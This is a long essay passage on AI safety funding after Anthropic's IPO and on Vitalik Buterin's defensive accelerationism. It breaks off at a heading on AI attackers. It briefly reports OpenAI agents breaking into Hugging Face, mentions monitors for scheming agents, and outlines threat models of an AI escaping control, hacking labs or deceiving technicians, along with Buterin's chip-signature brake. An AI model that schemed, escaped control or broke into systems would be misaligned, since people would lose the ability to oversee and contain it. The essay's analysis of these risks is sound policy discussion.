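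METR's recent work does not look especially favorable to Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, cites METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as fast as a year ago, largely with the help of AI. The finding alarmed safety advocates just after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. But shareholders could welcome faster progress, so the finding doesn't settle whether METR favors the company. The conflict of interest would be a problem even if every METR report were scrupulous. Tallinn has the same conflict, since his Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended a grant to METR while he owned part of the company that METR evaluates.

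A useful test of such conflicts is whether the policies a shareholder supports would raise or lower the value of his shares. Investors value Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars because they expect it to grow very quickly, and the cap on computing power that Tallinn wants would probably wipe out much of that value. This separates him from the bootleggers in Andreessen's story and is good evidence that he means what he says.

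The other main objection is that the two men made a dangerous race look respectable. Their sincerity does not answer it, because a sincere investor does more for a company's reputation than an obviously greedy one. Young researchers choosing an employer in 2021 must have given some weight to the fact that two of the field's main donors had put their own money into Anthropic. ERR News notes that people in AI safety are divided over whether to work at and invest in the companies or to support independent research without fuelling the race.

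Tallinn and Moskovitz could reply that Anthropic has earned at least part of its reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and is often severe about the laboratories, credits the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) with bold stands, sometimes at substantial cost, and with a relatively strong safety culture that he still thinks inadequate. He argues that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. It was worth having a better company in the field if someone was going to build these systems anyway, but if Anthropic made the others hurry, the world might have been safer with fewer companies, even slightly worse ones. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about this, because nobody can observe how the last five years would have gone without Anthropic.

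Some Anthropic staff doubt that the bargain was a good one. Nolan (2026), in *As Anthropic heads towards a $2 trillion IPO*, quotes a researcher who would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of getting through this alive. Rauno Miljand, managing partner of Tallinn's investment firm Metaplanet, told the Wall Street Journal that engineers who understand the risk must either run for shelter or try to steer events. But people can also try to steer events from outside the companies, as Tallinn has done through most of his grants. If he sold his shares when the lock-up ends and gave the proceeds away, he would no longer have a conflict of interest, though he would still have helped to start the company.

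## Has AI safety found other funders?

AI safety has found several new funders, but more than half of the money probably still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. The best overview is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds the field. It is published by Manifund, which runs a website where donors can fund projects. The table uses the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026 and adds each funder's share of the total.

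| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1,000 million | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | — | — | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
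| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45 million | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | 3% | $40 million | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2% | $20 million | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | 1% | $33 million | 2% |
| Total | $566 million | | $1,852 million | |

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises rich donors and mostly directs their money rather than its own. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also gives to animal welfare. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. The four smaller funders are BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, the Transformative AI Fund and Manifund.

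If the 2026 figures hold, Coefficient Giving and SFF's combined share of the total would fall from 78% in 2025 to 57% in 2026, while funding from all other funders would rise from $122 million to $788 million.

### How far to trust the figures

Much of the 2026 column is guesswork. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate, and the foundation has said only that it was finalising more than $130 million. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million to all its causes, including animals. Astralis seems to mean that it will raise $100 million this year, since its goal of making $100 million in grants is for 2027. For BlueDot and Manifund, the digest extrapolates full-year totals from what they had given by 1 November.

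Manifund's estimate for Longview fell by about $150 million between July and November because the method changed. In July, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million for the year by doubling the six-month increase in the running total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition instead uses a target of $200 million from Longview's old hiring materials.

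On a low estimate of the new funding, the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million in 2026, Astralis gives the $60 million it had raised by August, and Longview and Macroscopic give no more than they did in 2025. The total for 2026 would then be about $1.48 billion, and Coefficient Giving and SFF would supply 72% of it. So their share has probably fallen, but perhaps by only a few percentage points.

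The 2025 figures are more reliable. If we use Coefficient Giving's own, narrower total of $351 million and count only the $29 million that SFF gave to AI work, Coefficient Giving's share is 70% and SFF's is still 6%.

The table also counts some money twice, because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot, which now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.77 million through Manifund's website in the first ten months of 2026. Manifund doesn't think the double counting changes the general picture, and the overlaps it describes are small compared with a total of $1.85 billion. A bigger problem is that Coefficient Giving's figures are commitments, so a three-year grant can inflate the figure for a single year.

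### Mostly one fortune

The phrase "two fortunes" overstates Tallinn's share. SFF's main round grew so much in 2026 mainly because Moskovitz joined him as a second funder. Manifund reports that Tallinn is funding $34.1 million of the recommendations and Moskovitz $29 million. Tallinn funded almost exactly the same amount in the 2025 round. With the $10 million he offered Lightcone Commons, he supplies a little over 2% of the 2026 total.

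Moskovitz now funds 46% of the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), in which he previously had no part. Organisations that Coefficient Giving has turned down can still get a second opinion from SFF, because its recommenders judge applicants through the S-process. But a grantee who loses Moskovitz's goodwill now has fewer other funders to apply to.

SFF also had a difficult year. The chief executive of the company that runs its process said that some applications that evaluators had recommended never went forward. In October, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for one researcher three days after announcing it, because it objected to his public statements. SFF may have had good reason, but people who rely on a few donors have to consider how those donors will react to what they say publicly. Having more independent funders would make this less of a problem.

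Some of the smaller funders have shrunk. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived.

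The July edition of the digest concluded that every big funder except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI had become famous, but few rich people who were newly worried about it had started funding safety work. The German investor Jan Beckers has since committed €50 million over three to seven years, though his foundation had been making grants since 2023.

### Funds with several backers

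The AI Safety Fund was an early attempt to get companies and philanthropists to fund AI safety together. It began in late 2023 with just over $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The same four companies founded the Forum, an industry body.

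The fund gave more than $5 million to one group of 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 applicants. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users, and SecureBio received money to test whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. This work is useful, but $10 million is a tiny sum for four of the richest AI developers. The fund announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down.

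The fund's management also became less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so the companies' own association now manages money for research that tests their products.

Most of the more than $30 million that FAR.AI, a non-profit research laboratory, says it raised in 2025 appears to have come from one funder, Coefficient Giving. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) credits "a diverse group of leading organizations" and names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists a single grant of $28.675 million over three years from Coefficient Giving, which is about 95% of the total if the total was close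 to $30 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $919,000, most of it as a matching pledge.

Lightcone Commons is a more serious attempt to share costs. If two donors like the same project, each would rather let the other pay for it. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka 2026) explains that donors on the platform split the cost in proportion to their budgets, up to the amount they both want the project to get. Suppose Tallinn has $10 million to distribute and wants a project to get $90,000, while Moskovitz has $5 million and wants it to get $150,000. Tallinn pays $60,000 of the first $90,000, and Moskovitz pays the other $30,000 plus the remaining $60,000 that only he wants to give. Neither gains by waiting for the other.

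Donors can choose projects themselves or defer to evaluators, and nobody can veto another donor's grant. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. Anyone who fails to pay within two months of a round's end can't take part again.

Habryka's tentative list for the first round totaled about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, provided others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. By November, Habryka and his colleagues expected the round to distribute about $45 million. If Tallinn and Moskovitz kept to their original sums, they supplied only a third of the money, which would be real progress. But the site no longer shows how much either man gives, and it had published no list of grants by 1 November.

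The platform has done less to bring in new people to choose the grants. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, who judged applications for SFF in 2025, are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons, alongside Yudkowsky and Habryka. New donors who defer to them add money to the field but little new judgement about which projects to fund.

Tallinn is also trying to use donations to change what the companies do. SFF has announced a prize of $5–20 million for getting frontier laboratories to inspect one another under independent supervision. The inspections would look for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as the model escaping from its test environment. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million.

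### The OpenAI Foundation

The biggest possible new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that received 26% of OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) put the stake at around $130 billion, more than ten times Good Ventures' assets. In 2024, though, the foundation paid out about $7.6 million in total, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund.

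It now expects to invest more than $1 billion within a year across all its programmes, and $25 billion in the longer run on health and what it calls AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba divides AI resilience into biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He argues that developers' own safety work is not enough and that independent institutions should evaluate the models. But research on how teenagers use chatbots is not AI safety as Tallinn or Moskovitz means it, so some of the $250 million in the table probably should not count as AI safety funding.

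In June Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would announce them soon, but by November it hadn't published a list. Manifund wrote that AI safety groups had no way to apply to the foundation, which had publicly named only three people on its resilience team. The foundation has hired from the older funders, though. Its head of life sciences came from Coefficient Giving, and the man who ran Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the foundation in July.

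### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's flotation could bring in far more money than any funder in the table gives. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, but at least one founder planned to donate within weeks of the flotation.

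These are promises, and the founders can withdraw theirs. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the value of the giving depends on Anthropic's share price. On 24 November the shares were trading below the offer price, so the founders' pledge was worth less than $112 billion. Anthropic also contributes up to three dollars for each dollar its employees donate.

More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, according to a Financial Times count cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The same article mentions an estimate of $156 billion for all the commitments by Anthropic and its staff. That figure is what the pledged shares might one day be worth to charities, not the amount charities have received.

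Anthropic's accounts don't settle that either. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg reported a non-cash expense for charitable giving in figures the company showed investors before its public offering. Such an expense can record shares moved into a charitable account long before any laboratory or think tank can spend the money.

AI safety will also have to compete with other causes. Pollard quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who sees a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty, and animal charities are hoping for donations too. But if the founders kept their promise, even 1% of that $112 billion would give AI safety $1.12 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

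### Should safety groups take company money?

The best reason to take AI companies' money is that depending on one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is risky. When their foundation, Good Ventures, stopped funding some subjects in 2024, the grantees affected had few other donors to turn to. It also seems fair for companies that create a danger to pay for checking it. They can contribute things that ordinary donors can't, such as access to their models and computing power. In October Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years.

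An evaluator who hopes for another grant may write a kinder report even if nobody asks for one. METR refuses the laboratories' money for this reason, and Astralis also refuses donations from the laboratories' employees. Coefficient Giving announced in October that when it invests in for-profit AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy grants might affect. This is a good rule, and the same reasoning would apply to the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz gave away if the non-profit that holds them also funds AI policy.

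Zaremba cites Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products when they were new and often dangerous. Manufacturers pay for its tests, and people still trust its mark. But banks also paid the credit-rating agencies before 2008, and the agencies gave top ratings to mortgage bonds that then collapsed. Mistakes in bond ratings take longer to discover than mistakes in product tests, because a bad bond can look sound for years while a faulty kettle soon fails. AI evaluations are more like bond ratings, because a model that behaves well in tests may still fail later in ways nobody checked.

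Whether researchers can be independent of the companies that fund them depends largely on who chooses the grantees. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that the British government's AI Security Institute created for independent research. Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the institute selects projects through its existing process and that OpenAI says its money does not influence the choice. A researcher can take this money without worrying about what OpenAI will think of the results, which is harder when an industry body runs the fund.

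Advocates have a harder time than researchers finding other funders. A company may pay for better tests of its models, but it has little reason to pay a group that lobbies for limits on its growth. None of Zaremba's four areas covers campaigning for laws. If company money grows much faster than other funding, the field could drift toward work that companies find useful, and groups that want to restrain those companies would still need money from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

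## What is Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism?

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is the view that people should speed up technologies that protect them, avoid concentrating power, and take much more care with technologies that make attacks easier. Vitalik Buterin proposed it in November 2023 in "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay (Fortune, 2023). While Tallinn and Moskovitz mostly supported AI safety with money, Buterin's main contribution after FTX collapsed was this argument, which he addressed to accelerationists as well as effective altruists.

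### How he answered Andreessen

Buterin agrees with much of Andreessen's manifesto. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The world wars and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. He is therefore "very uneasy" about arguments for slowing progress, and he thinks American regulators are much too slow to approve drugs.

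Buterin argues, against Andreessen, that technology came to solve the problems it caused because people deliberately steered it that way, and that maximising profit alone would not have led them there. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them, and companies and governments to fund the research. The ozone example also supports using law to slow down a harmful technology, since the protocol worked by phasing out the chemicals that did the damage. Buterin's 2023 essay proposed very little of that kind for AI.

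### Why he treats AI as an exception

Buterin thinks the people who feared the printing press, the telephone and the aeroplane were wrong on balance. He sees AI as different because he thinks it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. His closest comparisons are humans surpassing monkeys and the origin of life.

Buterin's argument about extinction starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever goal an AI has, it will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. The Earth is full of resources, and people are an obvious threat to the AI's safety. Designers could try to give it the goal of protecting humans, but nobody knows how to make that goal hold up in situations they didn't foresee. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10% on average. He admits that the argument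 is speculative and has many steps, and he asks readers only to worry "at least a little bit".

Buterin has two other fears, which would remain even if AI never killed anyone. One is that people would become AI's pets. He compares a superintelligent machine that takes orders from humans to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could probably persuade the child to sign release papers.

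Buterin's other fear is permanent tyranny. Rulers of old empires could watch only so much, so their opponents usually had somewhere to hide. Buterin noted that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar automation would let 500 officials, or even five, control a whole country. Robot soldiers would also never refuse an order. Because of this fear, he won't accept a plan merely because it prevents extinction.

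### What the "d" stands for

The fullest definition comes from the sequel. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls the idea "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", which is a mouthful.

A defensive technology makes it easier to protect people than to attack them. "Differential" means speeding up such technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Effective altruists already called this idea differential technology development, and Buterin told them that d/acc was a "re-branding" of it. "Decentralised" means that the protection doesn't rely on a central operator that everyone has to trust, and "democratic" means that the people affected can take part in decisions.

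Buterin uses geography to link defence to freedom. Switzerland could leave most power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade, whereas no similar system developed on the open Eurasian steppe. Afghanistan is mountainous too, so being easy to defend is not enough to make a country free. But it's plausible that frightened people give more power to whoever promises to protect them.

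### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into the physical world and the world of information, and divides each of these again.

For large-scale physical defence, Buterin is less interested in missile shields than in infrastructure that keeps working when supplies fail, because he thinks most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war. This example fits poorly with his belief in decentralisation, since Musk's company SpaceX owns the satellites.

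Biological defence protects against diseases, and includes air filters, rapid tests and vaccines.

Cyber defence covers attacks, such as hacking, where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is. Buterin's favourite tool here is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, visitors could prove to a website that they hold a passport from a certain country without revealing who they are, which would let the website shut out bots.

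Informational defence deals with harder cases, such as misinformation, where people disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin admires Community Notes, the system on X that adds corrections to posts. It favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve of, rather than the most popular ones, so no official has to decide what is true.

### Clean air against a pandemic

Buterin's most detailed example is a pandemic in 2042. In it, a new virus appears that could have been five times as bad as Covid. Software updates soon let people's pocket air testers recognise it from one breath or from 15 minutes in a room. At first, most people do nothing and rely on buildings' existing filters and ventilation. Then about 60% of people follow a simple rule of wearing a mask if the tester beeps and staying home if they test positive, and two months later the disease is gone.

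The story works because an epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect three, and filters prevent half of these infections, the average falls to 1.5. If 60% of infected people also stay at home and infect nobody, it falls to 0.6. Starting from 1,000 cases, the tenth round of infection would then bring about six new cases. With the filters alone, the epidemic would keep growing, and the tenth round would bring about 58,000. These numbers are invented, and Buterin doesn't give his own figure for the filters, but the example illustrates why his story needs both the filters and the rule.

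None of this requires a central authority, whereas a quarantine needs a government to find infected people and confine them. The owner of a building can install a filter without asking anyone, and it protects everyone who breathes the air inside. The filter is also nearly useless as a weapon. In Buterin's story, the instructions for making a vaccine are public, so hospitals anywhere can follow them and outsiders can check them.

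Buterin thinks Covid showed the danger of relying on central authorities. If everybody waits for one authority to say how a disease spreads, an error by that authority misleads them all. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and vaccine mandates led to a political backlash.

Clean indoor air is hard to fund because a landlord who buys filters bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people his tenants would have infected elsewhere. Buterin funds some of this work through Balvi, an organisation created with the same cryptocurrency windfall that he shared with FLI in 2021. According to his 2023 essay, Balvi has supported air filtering in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, and research on ultraviolet light that disinfects the air. Balvi requires the projects to be open source.

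For larger sums he proposes "deep funding", a method of deciding how much each project deserves. It might divide a budget well, but it doesn't raise the money. People are bad at valuing things in isolation. In a study Buterin cites, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. So jurors compare only two projects at a time, and estimate how much more one of them contributed to a particular result. Each juror answers a small random sample of these questions, competing AI models estimate the rest, and the system gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors.

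### Too much power in too few hands

Buterin published his first essay on defensive accelerationism ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He thought the board had based a crucial decision on secret information and answered to nobody. He wrote that too many plans to save the world give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and trust them to use it well.

He had in mind several proposals from safety advocates, including one for a multinational consortium to build superintelligent AI. He thought such a consortium would naturally turn into a small world government. In nine online polls, he had asked his followers whether they would rather see AI monopolised by one group with a ten-year lead or delayed by ten years for everyone. The majority chose delay every time, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. The polls were small and his followers are hardly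 typical, but the result should still worry anyone whose plan needs the public to trust a single project.

He also thinks accelerationists trust too easily, because their enthusiasm for American military technology assumes that America will remain both dominant and good. A columnist for Unchained, a cryptocurrency publication, read his remark about small groups as aimed at both camps. The remark fits the accelerationists less well, since many of them would rather have no plan, but they would still leave a lot of power with whoever wins.

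Some opponents of a single AI project want many competing AIs, so that none can dominate. Buterin doubts that such a balance would last. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, that a small lead stays the same size in relative terms if all AIs grow exponentially, but widens if growth gets faster as an AI improves.

If one AI has a capability of 1 and its rival has 1.1, and each AI's capability is multiplied every year by one plus its current level, then after three years the first reaches 42 and the second about 66. The rival's lead has grown from 10% to 57%. Buterin has also seen how much work it takes to keep a balance within Ethereum, where it took a deliberate effort to bring the share of the most popular validating software down from over 70% to under 45%.

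Buterin's own proposal for reaching superintelligence is that people merge with AI. They would start with tools they steer constantly, such as an image editor in which the artist and the AI take turns. Brain-computer interfaces would then shorten each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually some people might run their minds on computers. He admits that the later stages "get weird". They are also a long way off, and superintelligent AI might be built before then.

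### Liability for users, developers and victims of hacking

Safety advocates responded to the first essay that good defences may take 50 years to develop, while human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. They argued that speeding up good technologies therefore isn't enough, and somebody also has to slow down the bad ones. Buterin called this the most compelling objection he had received and conceded that he had offered only "vague appeals" on this point, so in his January 2025 sequel he set out what he would support if the risk were high and the time short.

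Buterin is wary of rules that fit only current technology. SB 1047, the California bill that Musk endorsed, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a very good model for a reported $6 million. Buterin also expects governments to exempt their armed forces from AI rules, though he considers those forces the most likely source of a catastrophe.

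His preferred measure is liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, however the AI was built. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. If a company's AI agent wiped a hospital's records, the company would pay for the damage. Companies would then want agents that check before they act, and developers would have a reason to build them.

Many users are anonymous or too poor to pay for the damage from a disaster, so Buterin would extend liability to developers and to businesses that offer AI as a service. He describes this as a tax on control, meaning that anyone who keeps control of a model should have to use part of that control for the public's purposes. But he doesn't want liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits would keep small inventors out.

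His most original idea is to hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. Laboratories and data centres would then have a strong reason to secure their machines. But the rule would sometimes punish victims. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had used its machines to cause a catastrophe, both companies could have owed damages.

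### A standby brake on computing power

If liability seemed too weak, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare. He would save it for when an AI close to superintelligence had started doing things that risked a catastrophe.

A three-month training run would take two and a half years with a tenth of the computing power, and 25 years with a hundredth. Buterin also thinks such a cut could decide whether people won a fast-moving fight against an AI that had escaped their control.

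One way to prepare is to require owners to register their hardware and to verify where it is. His more elaborate version works through the chips themselves:

1. Manufacturers put a small trusted chip in all industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer laptops.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature. At least one of them has no military ties.
3. The hardware only keeps running if it receives all three signatures.
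4. The signatures are the same for every machine, so the three bodies can't authorise one owner without authorising all the others.

The last condition matters most to him. A government that orders a shutdown by law can quietly exempt its army, but a shared signature makes such an exemption very hard. He also wants every country to face the same limit, and he rejects the proposal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that America should race ahead and then more or less force China to accept restrictions.

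Three organisations would still hold a lot of power, even though Buterin distrusts small groups. They could not use it to favour an ally, but each could threaten to stop the whole industry by withholding its signature, because the hardware needs all three.

The brake also can't stop hardware that lacks the trusted chip. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft proposal on LessWrong for checking an AI agreement between rival states, has a related weakness. A commenter points out, and the draft's author agrees, that the scheme fails if a government can build data centres its rival doesn't know about.

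Buterin presents both measures as stopgaps. He expects that in about five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, so the delay only helps if people use it to build defences. He matches these defences to the ways an AI might take over: secure computers in case it hacks them, clean air and vaccines in case it makes a plague, and better tools for judging information in case it turns people against each other.

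### Private, local and verifiable AI

In February 2026 Buterin applied the same thinking to everyday AI after someone suggested that he "work on AGI". He objected that this usually means building what somebody else would have built two months later. He wanted to choose "a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration", he wrote in a post quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, a summary of the post, lists four projects.

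The first is private AI. People would run models on their own computers where they could. When they needed a larger model on a company's server, they would use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they had paid without letting the company link their requests to each other. Their own software would also check evidence that the server was doing what the company claimed, though such evidence can at most show which program the server ran, not whether the program is safe. Buterin does some of this himself. According to LeoDex's *Vitalik Buterin Builds Self-Sovereign AI Setup, Calls for Ethereum-Specific Models*, he runs a Chinese open-weight model on a laptop at up to 90 tokens (short pieces of text) per second.

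He also wants AI agents to hire and pay one another through Ethereum. ForkLog mentions deposits, reputation records and a way to settle disputes. An agent might put down a deposit that it would lose for doing the job badly, so agents belonging to strangers could work together without one company running them all.

The third project is to let a personal AI check things that people never check themselves. Before its owner approved a payment, the AI would read the code and warn of any fraud. Programmers who distrust authority have long said "don't trust, verify", but hardly anyone has time to read the code. A local model makes checking the code more practical, though its owner has to trust the model.

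The last project is to use AI to help groups make decisions. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Vitalik Buterin proposes personal LLMs to enhance Ethereum governance* (2026) describes personal models that would vote for their owners in online organisations, where few members follow every question. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* agrees that turnout is a problem but proposes that people keep voting themselves, with cryptography protecting their votes. Buterin's proposal is hard to reconcile with his criticism, written the same month, of "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI (ForkLog, *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, 2026), because letting a model vote for its owner lengthens that distance.

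Buterin has an interest in this, because Ethereum would gain users if AI agents paid each other through it. But he has also funded work that helps people who never use a blockchain. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that he recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and other systems for privacy and cybersecurity.

That autumn, he added a further principle that restricting what a model does is much less harmful than restricting who may use it. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that he approved on these grounds when the Chinese company Moonshot AI left advanced hacking skills out of the training data for one of its models. He fears identity checks for every conversation with an AI, and a society in which nationality and credentials determine which models a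 person can use.

### How d/acc differs from e/acc and from a pause

Calls for a pause have grown stronger since the 2023 letter. In November 2026, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The table compares that position with the two kinds of accelerationism.

| | e/acc | d/acc | A pause on AI |
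|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | All technology, above all AI | Defences such as clean air and secure software; AI tools that people steer | Safety research and shared rules |
| Slow down | Nothing | Technologies that favour attack; AI that acts independently of people; in an emergency, nearly all industrial AI computing | Training of the most advanced models, starting now |
| Leave to governments | As little as possible | Liability law, and agreement on a standby brake | Ordering the pause, enforcing it and deciding when it ends |

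A pause and the standby brake would need much of the same infrastructure, because both require knowing where the chips are. They differ mainly in timing. Supporters of a pause want to stop before there are warning signs, while Buterin would wait for them. Waiting is safe only if the signs come early enough and people agree on what they mean.

Buterin has since moved closer to the people who want to slow down now. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, many of which would limit or ban their construction. Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that five days later Buterin defended the movement against data centres and called a slowdown in the growth of computing power "quite net good".

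Buterin argued that slowing the construction of data centres would delay AI only briefly, because better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two. He also argued that the world needs the time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological threats. He thinks that slowing AI by a year would set science back by much less than a year, because research also depends on many other things. Better algorithms would limit the harm of a slowdown in construction, but they also mean that it would give the world only about two more years to prepare.

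## Does defensive accelerationism hold up as a middle position?

Buterin wrote "My techno-optimism" because his friends were fighting over AI and he hoped to combine the best ideas of both sides. According to *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, a 2024 summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours, both camps agreed that the essay was "basically reasonable". But these were people who liked the essay, and they could call it reasonable without committing to anything.

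### Who liked it, and who paid for it

*Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023) praised Buterin in Fortune four days after his essay appeared. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, also found defensive accelerationism hopeful. Wiblin said in the interview that perhaps his greatest fear was an AI out of human control, followed closely by totalitarian rule with the help of AI. He thought that many people on both sides shared these fears but ranked them differently. Buterin recalled that around 2020 the future accelerationists and the effective altruists had been "totally on the same team".

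Defensive accelerationism has attracted more praise than money. In 2024 Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, ran a programme for defensive technology with $250,000 of investment. The d/acc research group is an open discussion group and does not provide funding. Buterin himself has spent far more on the idea, including his $40 million for secure hardware and systems.

Other donors pay for the same kind of work without calling it defensive accelerationism. Tallinn's fund supports DNA screening, and the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend heavily on biological and cyber defence. But they might well have made the same choices if Buterin had never written his essay.

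### An attacker may need only one way in

Defences fail if attack becomes much easier than defence. Buterin replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that attackers can have the advantage in one area without winning overall, because strong defences elsewhere can compensate. He said that cannons made castles useless, but that it isn't clear war as a whole favours attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how secure computers could make up for weak defences against disease, and pointed out that nuclear weapons give attackers an enormous advantage.

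The commenter is right if the attacker can choose between routes. Suppose there are four ways to cause a catastrophe, and defenders stop 99.9% of attempts by three of them but only half of attempts by the fourth. An attacker who tries each route once will succeed just over half the time, and improving the other three defences would barely change that. Buterin is right if the attack has to get through several defences in turn, because defenders then only have to stop it at one of them. For example, an AI without hands might have to hack a laboratory, deceive a technician and then spread a virus through filtered air. If it has a 50% chance at each step, the whole attack succeeds one time in eight.

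Buterin also imagined a much worse disease than the one in his 2042 story. It kills 45% of the people it infects, and each case infects 18 others. If filters prevented half of these infections and 60% of infected people stayed home, each case would still infect 3.6 others. To end the epidemic, defenders would have to prevent more than 94% of infections.

He therefore relies on finding the disease early, by testing wastewater for unusual pathogens and watching social media for people who say they feel ill. He thinks watching social media might have detected Covid about a month sooner. It would work less well against his imaginary plague, which has such a long incubation period that most people would feel fine while they spread it. Wastewater tests would not depend on anybody feeling ill.

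### What if the attacker is an AI?

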